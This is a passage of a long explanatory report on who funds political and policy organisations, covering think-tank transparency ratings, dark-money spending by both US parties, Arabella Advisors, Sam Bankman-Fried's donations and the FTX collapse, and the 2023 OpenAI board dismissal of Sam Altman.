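| A, or five stars | Every funder of £5,000 or more, with exact amounts | Every donor, with amounts and the projects they paid for |
| B, or four stars | Funders behind at least 85% of that money, in narrow bands | Donors in four or more bands, with at most 15% anonymous |
| C, or three stars | Funders behind at least 50% of that money, in narrow or broad bands | All or most donors, in two or three broad bands |
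| D, or two stars | A minority of funders, or an unsystematic list | All or many donors, with little about amounts |
| One star | No equivalent | Some donors, unsystematically |
| E, or no stars | Nothing, or almost nothing | Nothing relevant or up to date |

The British project also requires organisations rated A, B or C to publish their total income. It is stricter than Transparify about intermediaries. An A-rated think tank may take no more than a third of its money from bodies that can hide the original donor, such as donor-advised funds, and a B-rated one no more than two-thirds. In 2026 the project added an E* rating for organisations that appear to have deliberately concealed their funding, according to the Who Funds You? *FAQs*.

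The two scales can rate the same organisation differently. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning London think tank, advertises an A from one and four stars from the other in its *How we are funded*.

The last full British audit, in 2023, covered 64 organisations, and 31 of them got a D or an E, the two lowest grades. Tibbitt and colleagues judged 14 of the 64 to be highly influential, based on mentions in British parliaments and reactions on social media, and eight of those 14 got a D or an E. The Institute of Economic Affairs rose from E to D by naming some of its funders. According to Who Funds You?'s *The Ratings*, the project has since concentrated on influential think tanks and the worst performers because it lacks the money to check everyone.

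*Following the money* (2024), a separate survey of more than 100 British bodies by Centre Think Tank, found that 32% named every funder who gave more than £7,500 and that right-wing bodies were less open than left-wing ones. But the pattern has exceptions. In 2018 Transparify's *Featured Five-Star Transparency* gave four stars to the conservative Heritage Foundation and criticised the institute run by Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, for apparently not disclosing its funders.

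Transparify counted 25 transparent think tanks in 2013 and 92 in its last full round in 2018. The increase suggests that public ratings can embarrass institutions into disclosing their funding, but some of it came from rating more think tanks, and those that already published their donors had the best reason to ask for a rating.

### Scoring the Stimson Center

The Quincy Institute began its own ratings in 2025, using five yes-or-no questions. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank in Washington with dozens of funders, scores as follows:

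1. It publishes a list of donors, which earns one star.
2. The list contains no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, for a second star.
3. Stimson updates the list every year, for a third.
4. It gives exact dollar amounts, which earns two stars at once and a total of five.
5. The last question, whether the list sorts donors into at least four funding ranges, is only for think tanks that don't give exact amounts.

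Stimson gives exact amounts "in almost all cases", so Quincy rounded its rating up slightly. The Brookings Institution refuses anonymity to companies and governments, but it loses the second star because nine anonymous sources gave it just under $4 million in 2023. It would have lost the same star for a single anonymous gift of $10,000.

The first edition of the Quincy Institute's think tank funding tracker rated the transparency of 50 leading American think tanks. Nine earned four or five stars, and 18 disclosed no donors. Quincy gave itself four stars and stated that it employed the report's authors. The latest edition, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), covers 75 foreign policy think tanks, about 40% of which name no donors. The others reported over $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. The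 Atlantic Council took the most contractor money, $2.53 million.

Quincy suggested that such funding might explain why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran in February 2026. This goes beyond the evidence, because Quincy did not compare the positions of think tanks that take such money with those of think tanks that don't. Quincy had warned in its own brief that the data do not imply causation. It had also reported there that two of the hawkish institutions with secret donors, the American Enterprise Institute and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, refuse money from foreign governments.

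Quincy also chooses which donors to track in a way that suits its cause. It adds up money from governments and arms companies but not from individuals or foundations, and Quincy itself began in 2019 with grants from the foundations of George Soros and Charles Koch.

### What a rating misses

A think tank can fully disclose its funding from an intermediary without revealing the original donor. DonorsTrust, which runs donor-advised funds for conservatives and libertarians, gave the American Enterprise Institute $1.95 million in 2024, according to AllSides. The institute publishes no donor list. If it did, this money would be listed under "DonorsTrust", and under Quincy's questions that entry could help the institute earn five stars. The British cap addresses this only when intermediaries supply more than a third of the money.

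Ratings also depend on organisations being honest. Asked how it knows that they are telling the truth, Who Funds You? answers, "We don't." The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published a donor list that left out its largest funder, the government of Bahrain. Leaked documents revealed that the institute and the government had agreed to keep most of the donations secret, and LSE (2017) estimated that the donations might amount to nearly half of the institute's funding. Transparify then had to create a new category, "deceptive".

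Most scales don't measure what a donor asked for in return. The Center for a New American Security, which Quincy gives four stars, took $250,000 in 2016 for a private report on an arms-control agreement that was making it harder for the United Arab Emirates to import drones. Its chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. A donor list with the right name and amount would not have shown that the money was for this report. Transparify's five-star standard comes closest to revealing such cases because it requires disclosure of which donor paid for which project.

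Even a complete donor list leaves out ties that don't involve donations. James Jones, a former national security adviser to President Obama, sat on the board of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another four-star think tank, while he owned consulting firms with contracts to advise the Saudi defence ministry. A rating based on donations would also miss Leonard Leo's advice to Trump about judges and the job interview at Tufton Street that Shahmir Sanni described.

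## Rivals that copied the right's networks and met the same charges

Rob Stein mapped the right's donors so that Democrats could imitate them. Stein had been chief of staff to President Clinton's commerce secretary and later became a venture capitalist. In 2003 he was showing fellow Democrats about 40 slides titled "The Conservative Message Machine's Money Matrix". Donors who saw them helped pay for liberal versions of the right's think tanks and donor seminars. Conservatives later accused the liberal groups of using dark money.

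### Stein's slides

Stein took his material from reports by People for the American Way, a liberal campaign group, and similar organisations, according to New Matilda's *Catching Up with the Republicans* (2006). Simon Rosenberg, who ran a centrist Democratic group and saw the slides that spring, says in The Nation's *Big $$ for Progressive Politics* that the narrative was not new. *Powerless*, by the foundation watchdog NCRP, describes an earlier report that made many of the same points. That earlier report argued that conservative funders saw themselves as part of a movement, while mainstream foundations paid for modest improvements in particular neighbourhoods. Foundation staff discussed it a lot but changed little. Stein did better with rich individuals, who were alarmed by George W. Bush's presidency and did not need a board's permission to spend their own money.

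Stein called nobody a villain and never used the word "conspiracy". He also didn't want an exact copy of the right's network. *Rob Stein Presentation notes* (Polgreen, 2021) records him telling progressive journalists that they could learn from conservative media but should not model themselves on it. Still, a chart of grants leaves out the decades conservative organisers had spent among voters who already agreed with them, and a donor who credits the right's success to money and publicity will overlook that work.

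In 2005 Stein and some of these donors founded the Democracy Alliance, a club whose members promise to give at least $200,000 a year to groups it recommends. The Alliance seldom handles the money itself. Stein said at the 2008 Democratic convention that it had put about $110 million into 30 groups over 30 months. The Capital Research Center, which reported his remark, called the Alliance "extremely secretive" and pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether a member made a grant on its advice or independently, a problem researchers also have with the Koch seminars.

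*When Political Megadonors Join Forces* found that the Alliance spread its members' gifts over many separate liberal groups, while the Koch seminars mainly supported organisations that the Koch network ran. Stein's donors had copied the meetings and the pooling of money, but not the central control.

### What the copies imitated

British Labour supporters had tried something similar 15 years before Stein. In 1988 the businessman Clive Hollick and the economist John Eatwell helped found the Institute for Public Policy Research to answer the free-market think tanks that had supplied Margaret Thatcher with ideas. It copied their practice of preparing policies for a party in opposition. Patricia Hewitt, its first deputy director, and David Miliband, one of its researchers, both became cabinet ministers under Tony Blair. Critics of the Institute of Economic Affairs point to the same kind of career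 in Liz Truss's government. Unlike the Institute of Economic Affairs, the Labour-leaning institute now publishes the names of its funders.

John Podesta, a former chief of staff to Clinton, founded the Center for American Progress in 2003 as a liberal answer to the Heritage Foundation. It copied Heritage's short briefings for busy legislators, and many of its staff later joined the Obama administration. It had a sister 501(c)(4) that could campaign, and Heritage did not set up its own until 2010. The Center kept its corporate donors' names private until December 2013, when it published a list as Podesta was about to join Obama's White House. Journalists had been asking whether those companies influenced its work, just as they ask about think tanks on the right.

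The American Constitution Society is the closest copy. History News Network traces it to liberal lawyers' shock at *Bush v. Gore*, the Supreme Court ruling that decided the 2000 election. Peter Rubin, a law professor, founded it in 2001. Like the Federalist Society, it has members at every stage of a legal career who meet, discuss ideas and help one another pursue government jobs and judgeships, according to Blue Tent's *American Constitution Society*, a guide for liberal donors.

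It did place people in government. Eric Holder, Obama's first attorney general, had sat on its board, and InfluenceWatch, a website run by the Capital Research Center, names several other senior officials with ties to it. But Democratic presidents have never relied on it for judges the way Republicans rely on the Federalist Society. About 30% of federal appeals judges are active members of the Federalist Society, according to Bird and McGee's research in *Actors in the Judicial Process*.

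Amanda Hollis-Brusky explained the gap to Law360. Liberal lawyers can build their reputations in many places, such as the American Civil Liberties Union or the American Bar Association, so the American Constitution Society is only one credential among several. The Federalist Society has close to a monopoly on the right. Because many elite lawyers lean left, a Republican president choosing judges also learns much more from a candidate having joined a conservative society at 23 than a Democrat learns from membership in the liberal equivalent.

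Steven Teles, who wrote a history of the conservative legal movement, offers another explanation. According to Law & Liberty's *The Most Influential Legal Organization*, he argues that the Federalist Society kept libertarians and conservatives together because it took no positions in court cases or before legislatures. The American Constitution Society did not copy that restraint when it rallied activists against Trump's nominees, but it may not have needed to, since its members were united against those nominees anyway. Hollis-Brusky's account is therefore more convincing, though luck also matters, since Trump filled three Supreme Court seats in his first four years while Obama filled two in eight.

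Demand Justice copied the Judicial Crisis Network, which campaigned for Trump's judicial nominees. Brian Fallon, formerly Hillary Clinton's campaign spokesman, started Demand Justice in 2018 to run advertisements and press senators to oppose those nominees. The next year it published its own list of possible Supreme Court justices, as Trump had done in 2016. A campaign group like this can be set up quickly because it needs money and staff, but not thousands of lawyers who have known one another since law school. Demand Justice also copied the anonymous funding. According to OpenSecrets (2021), a research group that tracks political money, it operated until May 2021 under the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which doesn't name its donors.

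### Arabella Advisors and the Sixteen Thirty Fund

Eric Kessler, another former Clinton official, started Arabella Advisors in 2005 to advise donors, and the firm later handled administration for nonprofits. By 2023 it was a $60 million business with 425 employees, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Advisors Dissolves After Years of GOP-Led Investigations* (2025). Its largest nonprofit clients were the New Venture, Hopewell and Windward funds, which are charities, and the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4).

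These funds offer fiscal sponsorship, in which a new project operates inside an established nonprofit. Donors give to the sponsor and name the project they want to support. The sponsor employs the project's staff, pays its bills and takes legal responsibility for it. Organisers can start work without creating their own nonprofit, which is why small charities of every kind use sponsors. The New Venture Fund alone sponsors more than 100 projects.

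The sponsor files a single tax return for everything it runs, so a project can have its own name, website and spokesman while the public cannot see its budget. Demand Justice, for example, had no public tax return of its own for 2018. A reader might also mistake several projects for independent groups. Critics accuse the think tanks around Tufton Street of encouraging the same mistake.

The Sixteen Thirty Fund spent about $141 million in 2018 and $410 million in 2020. The 2020 total exceeded the Democratic National Committee's spending, according to a New York Times report excerpted on the Election Law Blog. The fund had received anonymous gifts as large as $50 million and made grants to more than 200 groups. Not all of its spending went toward elections. OpenSecrets found that the fund gave over $57 million to liberal political groups in the 2020 cycle. Some of the rest went to other nonprofits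 that may also have campaigned, so the fund's full contribution to the election was probably more than $57 million.

Conservatives often use a much bigger number. InfluenceWatch's *Arabella Advisors Holdings LLC* puts the revenue of the nonprofits Arabella managed at nearly $1.7 billion in 2020. It calls them a "dark money" network that controls "a vast collection of activist groups". That total includes charities working on global development and the environment, which cannot legally support candidates. Democrats made the same mistake when they described all the income of Leonard Leo's nonprofits as money for choosing judges.

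"Controls" is also too strong, since Arabella sold services to funds that were legally separate. But they had close ties, and Lee Bodner, president of the New Venture Fund, had been a managing director at Arabella. The arrangement looks a lot like the one around Leo, whose nonprofit allies paid businesses connected to him.

Kessler said that Arabella took no part in partisan politics, and Bodner said that conservatives had mischaracterised the work. Kessler's defence may suit much of the charities' work, but it is hard to apply to a company whose clients included the Sixteen Thirty Fund. The fund's leaders gave a better defence when they said that they supported stricter disclosure laws but would use the existing ones until Congress changed them, so that the right would not be the only side to benefit. The attorney general of the District of Columbia investigated claims that Arabella had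 broken nonprofit tax law and concluded in 2024 that they were unfounded. This did not resolve the objection to donor secrecy, because keeping donors' names private was already legal.

In June 2025 the Gates Foundation ended a 16-year relationship in which Arabella had administered $450 million of its money. Some nonprofits then distanced themselves from the company to protect their own Gates grants. In November Arabella announced it was closing. The New Venture Fund led the purchase of its administrative business, with help from the Hopewell and Windward funds, and moved about 243 employees to a new company, Sunflower Services. The nonprofits now own the company that serves them, which answers the complaint that a private firm was running charities for profit but does not reveal their donors.

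### Pressure from Washington

Republicans in Congress had already held hearings about Arabella and introduced bills on nonprofits' political money. Trump went further in August 2025, publicly calling for criminal charges against George Soros. In late September, the New York Times reported, a senior Justice Department official told federal prosecutors to draw up plans for investigating Soros's Open Society Foundations. That month Trump also signed a memorandum that linked political violence to beliefs such as "anti-capitalism" and directed law enforcement to look for those funding the violence. The foundations denied paying for violence. Officials can aim an investigation at one side, whereas a disclosure law would have covered Barre Seid as well as Soros.

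The other main accusation concerns foreign money. Federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to American elections but lets them give to American nonprofits for other purposes. Conservatives accuse the Sixteen Thirty Fund of bringing in foreign influence because it receives large sums from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats on track to lose their dark money ‘security blanket’* (2026). Representatives of Wyss and the fund say they obey the law. The concern is reasonable, since a gift for research can free other money for campaigns, but a large gift does not show that this happened.

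In August 2026 Americans for Public Trust, a watchdog group, wrote to all 50 governors and to officials on six congressional committees about a new database of foreign gifts. Kapper (2026), in *Watchdog Sounds Alarm On The Left’s Massive Foreign Money Pipeline*, reported that the group had catalogued more than $5 billion from foreign governments, individuals and charities.

These efforts may also expose Republican donors. Freedom 250, a group linked to Trump, organised celebrations of the country's 250th birthday with tens of millions of dollars from sources it did not have to disclose. CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money* (2026) reported that the campaign against the left's funding could force the group to reveal more.

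### Which side hides more

OpenSecrets, called the Center for Responsive Politics until 2021, has tracked undisclosed election money since *Citizens United*. Other organisations have published its totals. Issue One's *Dark money spending since Citizens United set to eclipse $1 billion* (2020) gives ratios for 2010 and 2016, and the Investigative Reporting Workshop gives the liberal total for 2018. The conservative figure for 2018 is the $147 million total reported by the Capital Research Center minus the liberal total and $24 million from independent or bipartisan groups. The Fulcrum (2021) gives the 2020 totals, and Truthout's *Dark Money Donations for 2024 Are Outpacing All Prior Election Cycles* gives those for 2022. Massoglia, formerly of OpenSecrets, built on its method for 2024.

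| Election cycle | Liberal or Democratic side | Conservative or Republican side | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 part | About 11 parts | Spending reported by the groups themselves |
| 2016 | 1 part | Nearly 4 parts | The same |
| 2018 | $81.7 million | About $41 million | The same |
| 2020 | $514 million | About $200 million | A broader count of spending and contributions |
| 2022 | $318 million | $263 million | Contributions to political committees |
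| 2024 | $1.2 billion | $664 million | Contributions, reported spending, television and online advertising |

The definition changes from row to row, so the table is a poor guide to growth, but each row applies the same definition to both sides. Republicans led at first, and Democrats took the lead in 2018. The Democratic lead is smaller than some conservatives say. CBN's *Shadowy Dark Money Is Ruining Our Political System* puts liberal groups ahead by five to one in 2020, about twice the ratio in OpenSecrets' totals.

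Much of the Democratic lead in 2024 came from the presidential race. Future Forward USA Action, a 501(c)(4) that supported Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris, put more than $304 million into advertisements and its allied super PAC. That was about a sixth of the hidden money Massoglia counted.

Republicans may have regained the lead in 2026. The Washington Examiner counted $150 million from groups aligned with them in the year after the 2024 election, against $75 million from groups aligned with Democrats. Robert Maguire, a researcher at a Washington watchdog, warned that most spending comes in the last three months. He had reported that liberal groups were ahead early in the 2014 cycle, but conservative groups finished in front. *$1.4 billion in dark money* (Legum, 2026) gives that total from undisclosed donors in the midterms up to about two weeks before election day, but does not divide it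 by party.

Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) looked at the four super PACs that work for the parties' congressional leaders. It accused the Republican side of abusing secret contributions significantly more than the Democratic side, because the two Republican super PACs took 58% of the secret money. But they also took 58% of all the money the four raised, so both sides depended on secret money to the same degree.

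Senator Ted Cruz, quoted by CBN, calls Democrats hypocrites because they "thunder against dark money" and use more of it. He has a case, since Biden and Harris both denounced dark money and then relied on Future Forward, as Sludge (2025) points out. Conservatives are no more consistent. The Capital Research Center attacks Arabella's "dark money", but its own Parker Thayer told the Washington Examiner that Americans have a right to give anonymously "to a certain extent".

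Democratic senators voted for the DISCLOSE Act in September 2022, in an election cycle when their side was ahead. This is weak evidence that they were sincere, because they knew Republicans could block the bill. Better evidence comes from people with less to gain. Three Republicans joined three Democrats in the House to sponsor an earlier disclosure bill, and voters in Alaska, a Republican state, approved a measure that requires political advertisers to reveal the true source of their funds. So people often make the accusation for partisan advantage, but some make it against their own side's interests.

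Neither party can easily give up hidden money alone, because it would lose its anonymous donors' money while its opponents kept theirs. This is a stronger argument against the rules than the fact that both parties use hidden money, which does not by itself prove the rules are bad. Maguire describes a long dispute among Democrats after *Citizens United*, won by those who wanted to use the same methods as their opponents. The secrecy is also lopsided, because, as Maguire says, the politicians who benefit know exactly who gave.

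In the last weeks of the 2026 midterms, a nonprofit that was only a few weeks old and did not have to name its donors sent at least $26 million to a cluster of Democratic super PACs. A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

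## The FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis

Sam Bankman-Fried also hid some of his political donations, which he made with stolen money. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that few people outside philanthropy and Silicon Valley had heard of before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. A year later, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Critics now cite both events as evidence that the movement is a rich and secretive faction.

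### Bankman-Fried's money

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, met Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give much of his pay away. By about 2017, Bankman-Fried was among the largest donors to the Centre and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, according to *We need an independent investigation*, an anonymous post on the effective altruism movement's online forum. He worked at the Centre for about two months before he started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and sat on the Centre's board until 2019.

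Alameda was an effective altruist project from the start. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that its founders planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Two of the movement's donors provided the initial funding. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent the firm $110 million in cryptocurrency.

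Bankman-Fried opened FTX in 2019. In 2022 he set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term future, including the risks of AI. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher in the movement, ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. In less than nine months the fund gave away more than $160 million, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. It published a list of its grants, but outsiders could not see that Bankman-Fried was taking money from FTX's customers.

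Bankman-Fried's political giving was only partly public. He gave openly to Democrats, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Dem Megadonor Sam Bankman-Fried Gets 25 Years in FTX Fraud Case* places him among their biggest contributors before the 2022 midterms. A super PAC he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Oregon. After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told an interviewer that he had secretly given Republicans about as much as Democrats.

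Nobody has confirmed that total, but part of the method came out in court. FTX executives acted as straw donors, making contributions in their own names with Alameda's money. One of them, Ryan Salame, gave mainly to Republicans and pleaded guilty to a campaign finance crime in 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 300 political donations, according to InvestmentNews' *Bankman-Fried gets 25 years in prison for FTX fraud*. Bankman-Fried never stood trial for breaking campaign finance law because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him on that charge. Prosecutors instead used the donations to show how he had spent customers' deposits.

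FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw money it no longer had. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, put the customers' losses at over $8 billion. He lost his appeal in June 2026, in the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

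### What the movement's leaders knew

Some leaders had heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried years earlier. In April 2018 four Alameda executives asked him to resign, accusing him in a planning document of gross negligence and of lying for his own gain. He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. TIME reported that his co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Mac Aulay and the others reportedly said that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had promised to share ownership of the firm but made himself sole owner, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

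MacAskill has given a milder account. According to the anonymous post, he described complaints about poor management and excessive risk in interviews, and said he heard about the dispute only afterwards. Most of TIME's sources were anonymous, and one who spoke openly was a close friend of Mac Aulay, so it is hard to know exactly what Mac Aulay told him. But TIME saw emails in which a senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) likewise found that the Centre's trustees had discussed his conduct. Leaders therefore very likely heard doubts about his honesty as well as his competence.

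The New Yorker reported that another warning came in July 2022, when someone told a private online group of the movement's leaders that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime and that his reputation might get much worse. MacAskill says he does not recall seeing the message. According to the complaint in the anonymous post, no leader had publicly explained by mid-2024 who read the message or what they did about it.

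The warnings do not show that anyone knew about the fraud. The Alameda executives resigned a year before FTX opened, so they could not have seen Bankman-Fried take its customers' money, and none of them told TIME that they had foreseen it. Three of his colleagues pleaded guilty and testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known. They had good reason to name anyone else who knew, since prosecutors ask for shorter sentences for witnesses who help them.

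Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor, pointed out that this testimony agreed with the findings of his inquiry. Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent organisation, had hired his law firm, Mintz, to examine its relationship with FTX. Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures paid for the inquiry, so the sworn testimony is better evidence than Mintz's conclusion.

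Britain's charity regulator, the Charity Commission, also investigated Effective Ventures' British charity. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that two trustees had roles connected with FTX, and that it was not always clear whom they were acting for. The charity did not require new trustees to declare possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before the collapse. But the Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, and it praised the other trustees for protecting the charity's money once FTX failed. Effective Ventures' British and American charities paid the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022, as Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates*.

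Neither inquiry settled whether the movement's leaders had promoted a man they had reason to distrust, the question that most troubled people inside the movement. Robinson said Effective Ventures would not publish further details of the Mintz inquiry, to protect witnesses' confidences and its own legal privilege. Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures partly over its handling of FTX, and called for an outside investigation with public results. She said some leaders had ignored warning signs and presented Bankman-Fried as a good person.

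MacAskill's own messages support her. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill writes that he only wanted to introduce the two men and let them talk. But he had also vouched for Bankman-Fried, four years after Alameda's executives walked out.

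He also says he spoke so little for more than a year because his lawyers advised against it and Mintz indicated that it might abandon its inquiry if he published a draft he had written. The legal advice may have been sensible, but following it left the public with other people's accounts of what he knew.

A donor's dishonesty is a good reason to examine his business before taking his money. One commenter on the anonymous post wrote that none of the movement's organisations seemed to have thought this was its job, but doubted that a cheap check would have uncovered the fraud. Professional investors with much better access to FTX's accounts also missed it. The evidence therefore supports the accusation that the movement depended too heavily on one rich man and trusted him too easily, but contradicts the idea that its leaders helped him steal.

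### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The board's legal duty was to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, even at the investors' expense.

| Director | Main position | Ties to effective altruism | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None known | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | None known | No |
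| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | None known | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | On the board of a software firm co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded her research centre | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity | Yes |

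Open Philanthropy had pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky became a director as part of the arrangement. He left in 2021, the year Toner joined. Open Philanthropy had thus bought some influence over a leading AI company, but it had done so openly, publishing the grant and the reason for it.

The crisis began on a Friday and was over by the following Wednesday.

| Date in 2023 | Events |
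|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman, saying that he was "not consistently candid", and removes Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigns. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. |
| 18 November | Investors and executives press the board to bring Altman back. |
| 19 November | Talks fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. |
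| 20 November | Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offers jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to follow them, including Sutskever. |
| 21 November | Late in the evening in California, OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return. |
| 22 November | Altman prepares to resume his job. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever are to leave the board, while D'Angelo stays and is joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. |

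Some investors and commentators soon called the dismissal a coup by effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down. The board made this easier to believe by giving no examples of Altman's lack of candour. Shear wrote on 20 November that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner first explained herself at length on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

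By then the law firm WilmerHale had completed a review for the new board. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of worries about safety, finances or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it. The findings therefore support the board's account of its motives, but cast doubt on its judgement.

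### The sworn testimony

Sutskever gave the most useful evidence. On 1 October 2025 lawyers questioned him under oath for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. In the partial *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him to collect evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati.

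Altman's dismissal is hard to treat as the work of effective altruists. It needed four of the board's six votes, and Toner and McCauley, who had ties to the movement, had two. Sutskever wanted Altman gone for his own reasons, D'Angelo agreed, and Murati supplied the evidence. The movement may still have mattered, because it helped bring people onto the board who did not depend on Altman. The vote would probably have failed without Toner and McCauley, but their ties to the movement cannot explain why Sutskever and D'Angelo voted the same way.

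Witnesses at the 2026 trial described the same problem. Toner testified about "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner was defending a decision that had cost her a board seat, but Murati had signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. In May, the judge dismissed Musk's claims after the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right about Altman.

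The testimony also showed that the board had prepared badly. Sutskever had relied on Murati's word and had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He later supported Altman's return because he feared that OpenAI would otherwise collapse.

Sutskever gave supporters of the coup story their best material when he described talks with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. He said that on the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director but did not know which company approached the other first. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied on social media that she had not arranged the call and that he was wrong to say the other directors supported a merger. Even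 in Sutskever's version, the talks began after the dismissal and ended very quickly, so they look more like a search for new leaders by a board in trouble than the purpose of the vote.

OpenAI's lawyer tried to suggest a closer connection. She had Sutskever confirm that Toner and Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who runs Anthropic with her brother Dario. These relationships are real. Toner had also published a paper the month before Altman's removal that compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI, which Sutskever thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. The paper is fair evidence that Toner admired a competitor, but neither it nor the relationships show that anyone at Anthropic or Open Philanthropy asked her to remove Altman. The lawyer was also working for the company that Altman ran.

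Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A charity set up to protect humanity from dangerous AI might have to close a dangerous company, but many people took her remark as proof of fanaticism. Sutskever accepted in principle that such a charity might have to do this, though he thought the situation in 2023 came nowhere near requiring it.

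If this was an attempt at capture, it failed within five days. Altman had the support of Microsoft, the other investors and nearly all the staff. Toner and McCauley had a legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last.

### The story in 2025 and 2026

The two events allowed later critics to link the movement to a convicted criminal and an apparent plot. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups with rich backers, as part of a wider campaign against AI safety funders. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Bankman-Fried.

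Bankman-Fried did fund such work, but his Future Fund had closed three years earlier. The fund's $160 million, only part of which went to AI, equals about a sixth of Weiss-Blatt's total, and some recipients later repaid their grants. Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. Including Bankman-Fried made the list sound more sinister but added little money to it.

The attacks grew in September 2026, after several prominent figures in AI called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Three days later, the conservative site HotAir published *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, in which Strom (2026) argued that Anthropic and the groups calling for AI regulation were effectively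 one "clan". He compared their lobbying with Bankman-Fried's campaign for cryptocurrency rules and said much of Anthropic's original funding had come from a round Bankman-Fried led.

He is right about the money. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $580 million Anthropic raised in that round in April 2022. Anthropic had raised $124 million the year before, so his companies supplied about 70% of the money in its first two rounds. Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, but that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had links to the movement. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

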